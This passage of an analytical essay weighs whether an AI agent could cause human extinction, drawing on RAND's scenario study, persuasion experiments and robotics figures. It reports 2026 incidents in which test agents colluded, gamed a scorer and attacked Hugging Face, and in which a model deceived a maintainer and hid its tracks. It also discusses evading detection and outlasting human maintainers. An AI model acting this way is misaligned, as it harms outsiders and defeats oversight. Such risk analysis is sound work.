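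Live Science explains that the 98 would be 49 unrelated couples, and that someone would have to monitor and restrict their breeding. In a follow-up, the same team judged 500 a safer number. Survivors of a catastrophe would be whoever happened to live, perhaps with many relatives among them and too few people of childbearing age, so the figure of 98 is a poor guide to their prospects.

Moore and Smith differ mainly in what they assume happens after a disaster. According to *World ships* (2020), Moore had in mind the small groups in which people lived for most of history. These groups had plenty of land to move to after a local disaster, and if one group died out, others survived. Smith had in mind a closed population that carries everything it owns, will eventually be struck by a disaster, and has no "geographical reserve" to retreat to. *World ships* argues that Moore's figures are somewhat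 too low, because small human groups have always found partners in other groups nearby.

Which estimate applies after a catastrophe depends on whether the land is still habitable. If it is, a few hundred people could spread out and might eventually meet others, as Moore's small groups did. If the outside is deadly and people have to live in sealed shelters, Smith's far larger estimate applies.

For a rough comparison with other animals, a survey by Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, cited in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), found a median minimum viable population of about 5,000 across species. Human ancestors may once have numbered fewer than that. A genetic study described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* estimated that there were about 1,280 breeding individuals. The estimate depends on a model of how ancient populations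 left traces in DNA, and it leaves out children and anyone else who wasn't breeding.

A few thousand survivors, the number Michael Vermeer of RAND considers enough to revive the species, is therefore a reasonable middle figure. A population of 3,000 growing by 1 percent a year would reach 8 billion in about 1,500 years.

Pushing humanity below the minimum viable population would not necessarily end it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction, and concluding that one leads to the other requires assumptions about biology, the technology that remains, and what people do in the meantime. The harm from inbreeding builds up over generations, which gives scattered groups time to find one another and combine. The threshold is also defined by a probability, so some groups below it will survive and some above it will die out.

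### What RAND found

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published the RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They worked out in detail how an AI might kill everyone using each of three technologies often described as existential threats: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They asked only whether such an attempt could succeed, and they didn't count a collapse of society as success.

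The study started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single convincing scenario would have refuted this and shown that AI is an extinction threat. But no number of failed scenarios could prove the hypothesis, since the next one might work, so the study could never have shown that AI isn't one.

**Nuclear weapons.** The team found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to its report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer gives the reasons in Scientific American. Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 warheads. If they were spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, each would have to cover an area about the size of Jamaica. Vermeer adds that there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

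Most deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Being far from the fighting would not be enough to protect people. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, but notes that another team of modellers expects much less smoke. Even under the higher estimate, about 3 billion people would survive. Vermeer's team considered an AI that chose its targets to produce as much smoke as possible, and concluded that there would still be less smoke than the ash from the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could survive an impact of that size.

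This finding depends on today's arsenals. In the 1980s the world had more than 70,000 warheads, almost six times as many as now, and an agent that controlled the relevant industries might build more. The RAND team concluded that AI could not overcome *existing* constraints, which doesn't rule out extinction by some future arsenal.

**Pathogens.** The team could not determine whether a deliberate pandemic would be likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. Vermeer thinks one could probably make a biological threat that spreads around the world quickly and kills nearly everyone it infects. But even if a disease killed everyone who caught it, 800,000 people would again be left alive if one person in 10,000 never caught it. Communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and an attacker would then have to find and kill the survivors in some other way.

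Natural disease has rarely caused extinctions. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infection contributed to only 3.7 percent of the known extinctions of species between 1500 and 2008, and he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. This record is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker would be trying to cause extinction. His survey comes close to RAND's view of such attacks. He cites researchers who think human extinction caused mainly by an engineered disease is extremely unlikely but don't rule it out.

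**Heating the planet.** The team's most worrying result concerned gases that industry can make, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the amount of plastic made each year, would leave no place on Earth where people could live. In Vermeer's view, ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even to the poles.

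The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" and says it could falsify the report's hypothesis. The heat would reach remote islands and mountain valleys without anyone having to find them, so remoteness, which protects people from bombs and infections, would not protect them. A group might last for a while in a cooled shelter that produced its own food, but like Smith's spaceship crew, it would have nowhere to go when something broke. ÓhÉigeartaigh's survey considers only warming from ordinary human activity, so it provides no independent check on this result.

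Neither of the last two scenarios clearly refutes the hypothesis, because a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat would need both a role for AI and the death of everyone. The team could see what an AI might contribute to the pathogen scenario, but not whether everyone would die. They thought heating could kill everyone, but wrote that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental".

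### Why it would be slow

Both threats that RAND could not dismiss would take a long time to carry out. In the heating scenario, the attacker would first have to manufacture the gases. Making 300 million tonnes, for example, would take 300 years at a million tonnes a year, and finishing in ten years would require making 30 million tonnes a year. Operations of that size use raw materials, electricity and transport, which other people can notice. Once the gases are in the air, the oceans absorb much of the extra heat and delay the warming. The attacker would have to hide its purpose, its actions and their effects for as long as people could still intervene.

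A pandemic could spread much faster, but only at first. Vermeer expects that after society had begun to collapse, the attacker would have to take further action to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Power stations, transport and communications would be failing by then, which is one reason the team lists the ability to operate without human support among its four requirements.

People may be unable to stop even a slow attack. Gases that stay in the air for centuries would keep heating the planet after everyone had understood the danger. The delay helps only if people recognise the threat early enough and still control the means to respond.

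According to the RAND report, a capable attacker might well combine several methods. Suppose each of two methods kills all but one person in 10,000. If the methods missed people independently of each other, both together would leave only about 80 survivors. But remote communities that escape one method are likely to escape the other too. If exactly the same people escaped both, 800,000 would survive. A second method therefore helps most when it works differently from the first. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks combined threats are more dangerous than single ones, but still calls total extinction "a very high bar" for several threats together.

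Survivors would face further dangers even if no attacker pursued them. The report, as The Sociable quotes it, warns of "a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving human population", because a small and poor population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But if an agent needed every human dead and left the last few thousand to chance, it could not be sure that they would die out, or know when.

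### Methods outside the list

RAND's team examined three technologies that people already understand. A superintelligence might find a fourth, and studying the known ones would not reveal it. This is the main objection to the study's method. (Some critics also object that an AI would take control before it killed anyone, which would make the task easier.)

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may resemble gorillas wondering how humans would defeat them. On this view, any list of methods that people draw up is limited by what they can think of.

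History gives the objection some weight. Someone in 1800 listing ways to kill everyone might have thought of spreading disease, but could not have named the other two ways RAND considered, because nobody knew about nuclear fission or that certain gases warm the planet. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies that don't exist yet plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of human extinction. His claim is about technology in general, whoever develops it.

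The usual reply is that nobody can check an unnamed method. If the answer to every failed scenario is that a superintelligence would use something else, no finding could count against the claim. The political scientist James Fearon raises a related difficulty about superintelligence itself, asking how anyone can usefully define something "that, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". Rendall and colleagues take him to be offering a reason to discount the threat, and answer that a thing can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

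They are right that failing to imagine a method of extinction is not evidence of safety. But the example of viruses supports less than it seems to. People before modern medicine could see that something was killing them, even though they didn't know what it was, whereas an unknown method of extinction has produced no deaths that need explaining. Some things people search for also turn out to be impossible. Inventors tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, and a more intelligent inventor would have failed too, because the laws of physics don't allow one.

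How much a search like RAND's should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose someone starts with a probability *p* that a quick and easy route to extinction exists, and thinks that a team of human experts would find such a route with probability *f* if there were one. If the team finds nothing, the probability should fall to

*p*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *pf*).

Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that a route exists, and thinks the team had a 90 percent chance of finding it, should drop to about 9 percent. Someone who starts at the same point but gives the team a 10 percent chance should drop only to about 47 percent. Both can accept everything in the RAND report and still disagree, because they differ on how much of what is physically possible human experts can see.

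General limits can sometimes settle a question about unknown mechanisms. ÓhÉigeartaigh recounts that when people feared particle physics experiments might destroy the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays often collide at much higher energies than any accelerator reaches, without disastrous results. That is evidence against any such mechanism, including ones nobody had thought of, so physicists did not have to examine each one.

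Some sceptics argue that AI faces such a limit. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, records the view that runaway AI would need more energy and material than the Earth can provide. That objection may hold for a machine rebuilding the whole planet, but killing people takes much less. If Vermeer's figure for the heating scenario is right, the material needed would weigh less than the plastic the world produces in a year. No known limit on energy or materials rules out extinction.

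A weaker constraint does apply to unknown methods. Any method must either reach every person or change something that every person depends on. Reaching everyone means reaching people on islands, on ships, in shelters and in hiding, while the alternative is to change the air, the climate, the food supply or something equally basic over the entire planet. The constraint gives critics questions to ask about any proposal and explains why a very lethal weapon may still be far from sufficient, but it doesn't show that either approach is impossible, or even slow.

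One way to show that a pathway exists is to describe it, as RAND's team tried to do, so that others can check each step. It could also be possible to show that a pathway must exist without describing one. Mathematicians routinely prove that something exists without identifying it. For example, if a city has more inhabitants than any person has hairs on their head, and nobody is bald, two inhabitants must have exactly the same number of hairs, though no one can say who they are. The proof works because it starts from facts about the city. The claim that a superintelligence would be far better than people at finding methods is about the searcher, and it doesn't imply that there is a method to find. The chess analogy has the same gap because it rests on the players' skill.

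To make the inference a proof, defenders would need another premise about the world, for example that physics allows many more ways of killing everyone than people have discovered. The history of technology makes this premise fairly plausible, which may be a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove the premise.

The argument that an agent *could* end humanity doesn't need this inference. If the RAND team's calculation about heating is correct, which anyone can check, at least one method is physically sufficient. That method requires industry on an enormous scale, years of concealment and some way to keep operating as society breaks down. The heating scenario therefore doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone quickly, with few resources and no warning. That claim depends on methods that nobody has described.

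## Access to machines, human help and secrecy

The heating scenario requires industry and years of concealment, and intelligence alone doesn't provide either. The argument's fourth premise is that an agent could get both.

Vermeer's team at RAND listed four requirements for an AI to end humanity: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems such as nuclear launch systems or chemical plants, the ability to win human help and stay hidden, and the ability to keep operating without people. In Scientific American, Vermeer says none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident and each would be "immensely challenging" to carry out. He still thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

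Sienicki and Sienicki name six conditions for an autonomous AI to cause an existential catastrophe: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They count permanent collapse and disempowerment as existential catastrophes, so an AI could meet the conditions for one of those and still be far from killing everyone. RAND's team considers all four of its requirements necessary, but Sienicki and Sienicki say such properties are not sufficient for catastrophe and are not a universal checklist. For example, people can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy.

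The two lists merge into seven conditions:

| What the agent needs | RAND's requirements | Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions | Could intelligence alone obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extinction objective | Objective | None | Not as a final objective |
| Skill at planning | None | Capability, strategic competence | It is part of intelligence |
| Freedom to act without asking | None | Autonomy | People grant it at first |
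| Access to physical systems | Control of key systems | Access | Only by enlarging access it already has |
| Human help | Persuasion | None | Sometimes, if it can reach people |
| Secrecy | Hiding its actions | Weak safeguards | Partly, depending on who is watching |
| Continued operation | Carrying on without people | Persistence | Only if machines can replace human labour |

The match is rough. What an agent can do depends on its tools, so part of "capability" belongs with access. Weak safeguards still matter after people have noticed the agent, when secrecy no longer helps it.

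The last column shows, for each condition, whether a superhumanly intelligent agent that lacked it could use its intelligence to obtain it or would need it supplied from outside. Strictly, every agent needs something from outside, because a program on an unconnected computer whose output nobody reads can obtain nothing. Somebody has to give it at least one channel to the outside, even if that is only a user who reads its answers. People disagree about how far an agent could get from there, most sharply over machines, human help and secrecy.

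### From one computer to many machines

Power grids, waterworks, factories and laboratories run on software, and software has flaws. An agent that found flaws faster than defenders repaired them could move from one system to the next. It could also earn or steal money and pay for access to whatever it couldn't break into. On this view, a highly intelligent agent needs only a little access at first, because it can use that access to gain more.

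AI agents widened their own access in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent has to break into a target program and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another but did not, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. That was too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI assistants, which they describe as often unreliable.

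About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a message board that nobody had authorised. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and the agents managed to run their own programs on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

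By cooperating, the agents probably got further than any of them would have alone. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Holden Karnofsky's argument that many AI copies could act like a rival population depends on the copies sharing an aim. Hundreds of these agents came to share one without anyone arranging it, because they faced the same obstacle and had similar training. Their coordination still sometimes broke down into conflict.

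The agents started with some access, which matters for the test. OpenAI had given them computers to work on and a shared service for installing software, where they found one another. They gained more access through other people's mistakes, including login details left exposed on the internet. They expanded this access with considerable skill.

They also reached only computers and data, and METR describes no agent that took control of a factory, a vehicle or a weapon. The agents looked for a general method of beating the scorer but did not find one in the days METR examined. Their activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in the blog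 Planned Obsolescence. It deserves that name as evidence about whether agents can break into computers and cooperate without permission, but it is much weaker evidence about control of the physical world.

Sceptics can point out that an instruction works only on equipment that can carry it out. Some machines have no network connection, some have mechanical limits that no software can override, and many need a person to load, clean or repair them. An intruder who controlled every screen in a chemical plant still couldn't make the plant produce something for which it had no raw materials. The heating scenario would probably also need new plants, which an intruder can't build just by breaking into computers.

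An agent could plausibly take control of existing connected machines by hacking them. It is much less plausible that hacking would give it machines that haven't been built yet, since building them would require human workers or robots that could do their work.

### Getting people to help

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the limits of AI covered both forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests. Recent experiments bear on the claim about persuasion, but nearly all of them test the easier task of changing people's opinions.

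*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than human experts. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, then were randomly assigned to a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders ranged from 132 people recruited online, who served as a baseline, to elite debaters. The best persuaders could prepare in advance and win large cash rewards. The debaters returned for a second study with about eight hours of extra coaching, including feedback on how persuasive they had been.

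Other experiments also found chatbots more persuasive than humans, but compared them with a weaker human effort. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots arguing for immigration moved opinions by an average of 0.203 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted no more than a minute, however, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and could answer objections. Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from having a conversation at all. The chatbots agreed to do the persuading in every conversation, which matters for anyone who hopes that AI systems would decline such work.

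AI persuasion seems to work in speech too. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that people's views shifted more after AI persuasion than after control conversations, including among 24 people who talked with the AI aloud. The experiment had only 171 participants, 162 of them in the three persuasion groups, which leaves nine for the control group.

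Persuading someone may not require much insight into them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared o3, an OpenAI model, with human persuaders who earned a dollar for each success. The experiment kept 184 of its 413 trials, mostly because many of the people to be persuaded had not started from the choice that suited their assigned values. The paper concluded that such models can persuade without planning around what the other person believes and wants. Recruiting someone for a dangerous task over months would presumably take more of that planning than a short game does.

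Donations come closer to what a hostile agent would need, because giving money is an action. In the two studies of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written by AI raised more than appeals written by people. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the human writers in the second study were lay people, not professional fundraisers. Giving to charity also isn't against a donor's interests in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor meant. Their prediction therefore looks wrong about persuasion in general, but it remains untested in the form they made it.

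All these experiments report averages, but an agent in search of helpers would care about exceptions, because it needs only a few people who will do a great deal. Suppose it put a harmful request to 10 million people and one in 100,000 agreed. It would gain about 100 helpers. But if one person in 1,000 reported the request, there would also be 10,000 reports. RAND's third requirement combines persuasion and concealment, and in this example they conflict, because asking more people brings more reports as well as more helpers. An agent that chose its targets well could gain more helpers and prompt fewer reports, perhaps by a lot, but published averages aren't enough to estimate how much.

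Helpers may not have to agree with the plan, or know that there is one. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb. Most of them did ordinary jobs for wages without knowing what they were making. An agent with money and a plausible company might get a lot of work done the same way, without unusual powers of persuasion. But the project relied on a government at war for money, land and secrecy laws, and Soviet spies still found out about the bomb.

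Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out in reply to Vermeer that an agent already in control of a country could give orders without needing to persuade anyone or hide anything. This is a fair objection to treating persuasion and secrecy as strictly necessary, but it assumes that the agent has already won a contest for control.

### A test that reached real people

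In the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, an AI system tried to deceive people outside a laboratory without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. To see the most the models could do, it had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking.

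According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the model's 43 runs were affected, or about 21 percent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

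The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being vigilant. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had what it needed.

Mythos 5 may have taken the people for part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers later tested this by recreating the situation with simulated responses, so that nothing could reach the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary from which the model resumed its work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still continued the attack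 in every sample. When asked directly, it mostly answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that this would cause harm.

The incident is evidence that a present-day model will try to manipulate strangers when this seems useful for a task. It is not evidence that the model is good at manipulation, because the person it tried hardest to persuade refused. AISI had also supplied the internet connection that the model used to reach that person. The agent was trying to solve a hacking puzzle, and its willingness to deceive one maintainer for that purpose doesn't show how many people a more capable system could persuade to help with a project that would kill them.

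### Staying unnoticed

Secrecy is the condition that gets harder as a plan gets longer. If each of *n* actions has an independent probability *d* of exposing the plan, it stays hidden through all of them with probability

(1 − *d*)^*n*.

If each action carries a one in 1,000 risk of detection, the agent has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 actions undetected and a 0.7 percent chance of completing 5,000. An agent careful enough to reduce the risk to one in 10,000 would have a 61 percent chance of completing 5,000. Real risks aren't independent, however. One suspicious event makes people look harder at the next, so the agent's chances are worse than these figures imply. But an agent that disabled the people or programs watching it would face lower risks from then on.

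Intelligence can reduce *d*, because a clever agent anticipates what will look suspicious. But an agent can't work out by reasoning alone which checks somebody has installed. The agents at OpenAI assumed that the scorer would read their records to see whether they had obtained the proof honestly, and they spent days on ways around this check. METR understands that OpenAI had never put the check in place, so a much simpler form of cheating, which the agents had worked out within hours, would have succeeded. A system with better judgement would make fewer such mistakes, but it would still have to guess about any safeguard it could not observe.

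Those agents were hiding from the scoring program more than from people. At least 96 of the records METR studied contain actions that the agents had disguised, and all of these actions were apparently small trials. Whenever the agents gave a reason for the disguise, it was to fool the scorer. They left their own written reasoning untouched, which is why the investigators could later follow so much of what happened. An agent seriously trying to hide a plan from humans would not usually leave such a record, so the incident reveals little about how well AI agents could do so.

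At AISI, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Nobody had built a system to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the agents' unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier.

An action can go unnoticed in a large volume of records even when the agent does nothing to conceal it. In a separate set of incidents, an outside partner's tests left Claude models connected to the open internet by mistake, and the models entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records and found three cases. A fourth, from January 2026, was discovered only in August, in a set of records that the first search had missed, although Anthropic had the record of it all along. The company then widened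 the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Developers hope to catch such things sooner by having other AI systems read an agent's reasoning. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Mythos 5 often convinced itself, on inadequate grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor reading such reasoning finds an agent that seems to believe it is harming nobody. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, its own monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in an earlier incident.

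An agent might also operate in full view if nobody knew who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during an enormous cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Their preferred responses differed widely depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some were incompatible. Many thought that current means of response would not be enough. The organisers wrote the AI's success into the scenario, so the exercise can't show that any system could do this. It does suggest that confusion about the attacker could give an agent time that it would otherwise need complete secrecy to get.

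People would notice some effects even if they misunderstood the cause. Scientists in many countries can sample the air, and they would detect gases in the quantities that the heating scenario needs. An agent could hide a factory's purpose from its workers far more easily than it could hide those gases. A fast-spreading disease would become apparent as people fell ill. For both of the threats that RAND could not dismiss, the agent would therefore need secrecy mainly during preparation, and afterwards would have to rely on people being unable to respond.

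### Access that people give willingly

An agent could use hacking or deception to get access that people would refuse to give, but it may need neither if people grant the access because it is useful. A grid operator might let an AI system balance supply and demand because the system reacts faster than the staff do. Researchers might let one choose the next experiment and send it straight to automated equipment, giving it experimental knowledge that it couldn't get by thinking alone. A military commander might let one select targets for fear that an enemy with quicker systems would win. In each case people grant the access knowingly, and the system may be working as promised.

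This is already happening on a modest scale. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper on AI competition, cites a survey of companies that use AI. Almost a quarter were using AI agents at least moderately, and only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Jackson adds that governments, including the US government, are rapidly bringing AI into their work, from administration to national defence. He expects this to cause a steady run of accidents, most of them far less serious than a national catastrophe.

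The result of the test changes if people give the agent access willingly. The access still comes from outside the agent, as the sceptics say it must, but people grant it because the agent is intelligent. A more capable system is more useful, so people have more reason to connect it to things. Access would then tend to grow with intelligence, even if no AI system schemed to get it. Sceptics who rely on a clever program being disconnected from a power station have to explain why the station's owners would keep it disconnected.

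Owners grant permission for particular jobs, so a system that schedules maintenance at a waterworks doesn't necessarily control the pumps. Where a mistake could kill people, owners may keep a person involved in the decision, because the law requires it or out of caution. Narayanan and Kapoor propose giving each system only the access its task requires. This is slower and less convenient, so competition will tempt some owners to skip it.

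Access may also be divided among many copies of a model. If a thousand organisations each connect a copy to one piece of equipment, no copy has much access. Together they might have a great deal, but only if the copies shared an objective, could reach one another, and would act together against the people they worked for. Before July 2026, whether copies would do the last of these was mostly speculation. The agents at OpenAI have since shown that copies nobody meant to connect can find one another and join in something they recognise as wrong, though they did so for a better test score and not for anything larger. Owners can also withdraw access, provided they notice a reason to in time and can still run the equipment without the system.

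## Whether the agent could do without human maintainers

Computers, power lines and pumps wear out, and for now people repair them. An agent with access to every machine it wanted would still need somebody or something to keep those machines working. If it killed the people who maintain them, it might stop running before it had killed everyone else.

### What keeps an AI system running

A large AI system runs on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so they need cooling for as long as they run. Chips, fans, pumps and power supplies fail, and technicians replace them with parts from factories elsewhere. Other crews repair the grid that supplies the electricity. After hackers cut off power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers.

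The journalist Timothy B. Lee mentions that attack in a 2023 article for Understanding AI, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He writes that electricity and the internet depend on large staffs who constantly fix things, though people think of both as automatic. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any superintelligent AI connected to it.

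Making a replacement chip takes far more people than installing one. A factory called a fab makes the chip with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto a thin wafer of silicon. Other companies make the wafer, the lithography machines and the chemicals. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra starts the supply chain at the specialised mines that supply very pure quartz. A mine needs diggers, fuel and spare parts, a digger needs steel and tyres, and lorries and ships must carry everything from one step to the next. Lee quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who says of industrial tools that "every one of those tools relies on another layer of tools below them".

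The total number of people this requires is unclear. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining the world's AI systems currently takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and count the people in it.

Some of these people know things that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. But the time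 that experiments take would limit how fast the agent could learn this way, and its existing chips would be ageing meanwhile.

### The dependence argument

Lee sums up the situation as "AI needs us more than we need it". The argument is that an agent can act only while its hardware, energy and supplies last, and people maintain all of these. To kill everyone, the agent would have to kill its maintainers, and it would then stop, possibly while some people are still alive. It will therefore fail unless it waits until it is self-sufficient, meaning that it can maintain its hardware, energy and supplies without human labour.

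Cotra worries far more than Lee about AI taking over, but she accepts most of this. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us".

The argument is that an agent would not want to kill everyone too early, because doing so would destroy the agent too, and that it could not finish even if it tried. Whether either claim is true depends on what the agent wants.

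### Three agents

Bostrom's pi calculator is designed to compute as many decimals of pi as possible. Every further decimal takes more computing, so the calculator needs chips for as long as it exists. Cotra's definition of a self-sufficient AI population is slightly stricter, since it requires the systems to keep making more copies of themselves after every human has suddenly died. The pi calculator could just replace parts as they break, but making a thousand chips a year takes nearly the same variety of mines, chemicals and machines as making a million. The calculator would also have to find new raw materials as old deposits ran out, and protect itself against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

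Both halves of the dependence argument apply to this agent. If it killed everyone before it had an industrial economy that ran without people, it would lose all the decimals it could have calculated later.

Now consider an agent that needs to last only until the last human dies. It doesn't care what happens to its hardware afterwards, so it can use up what it has. Suppose that 10 percent of its computers fail each year and nothing replaces them. The time until only a fraction *m* still works is

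ln(*m*) / ln(0.9) years.

An agent that needs half of its computers could continue for about 6.6 years, and one that needs only 1 percent could continue for almost 44 years. The agent could free a great deal of hardware by no longer serving customers or training new models.

Real failures are less orderly, because a broken transformer can shut down thousands of working chips at once. A public grid without maintenance crews would probably fail long before the chips did, so the agent would need its own power supply, along with a stock of spare parts and machines that could fit them. This is more than any AI system controls today, but far less than an industrial economy. The agent would need no mines or chip factories, because it would replace chips from its stock rather than make new ones.

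How long the agent's stockpile has to last depends on the survivors. A self-sufficient community can have children while the stockpile shrinks, so if the agent hadn't found a remote village after 30 years, the village might be larger and the agent's machines would be older. A stockpile is therefore enough only if the agent can reach everyone before the supplies run out, or if its method doesn't require reaching people one group at a time.

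The last case is an agent that wants every human dead and is indifferent to its own end. The claim about motive doesn't apply to this agent, because it loses nothing it values by dying with its maintainers. The claim about ability still applies wherever the plan needs the agent to keep acting. For example, the agent can't search for survivors after it has stopped working.

But some methods would keep working after the agent stopped. In RAND's heating scenario, the gases would go on warming the planet for centuries after the factories had closed. The agent would have to operate only until enough gas was in the air, and during that time most people would still be alive and maintaining the power stations. It would need secrecy and a great deal of industry, but hardly any self-sufficiency. RAND's team lists the ability to carry on without people as one of its four requirements, which seems too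 strong for this agent and this method. The agent would be less certain of success, however, because it would no longer be running to detect a few people surviving in a cooled shelter.

### Keeping people at work

An agent might also keep some of its maintainers alive. At first it would not have to force or trick anyone into maintaining its machines, since technicians already do this work for wages. Once people began to die in large numbers, many technicians would presumably stay at home, look after their families or switch the machines off. The agent would then have to coerce them or mislead them about the cause of the deaths.

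Cotra describes people wearing head cameras while an AI system tells them what to do through earpieces. The people would need no expertise, because the AI would supply it. Lee agrees that this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people the agent would need. Cotra asks whether a few thousand could be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered across many places. Somebody has to crawl under a building to connect a cable, and if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Even where a robot does 99 percent of a job, a person has to be present for the remaining 1 percent. Cotra points out that if an AI system needed only hundreds or thousands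 of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could sustain it. If it needed tens of millions, it would have to rule a population the size of a country's.

An agent that wants extinction cannot rely on human workers to the end, because it has not succeeded while they live. But they could shorten the time that it must manage alone. If they kept its machines running until nobody else was left, a modest stockpile might be enough for the remaining time. The dependence argument therefore does not show that the agent needs a full industrial economy, even if its plan takes many years.

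### Robots in 2026

Robots could eventually replace all these workers. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. But most such robots do one job in one place, such as welding car bodies, and can't walk to a substation and repair it.

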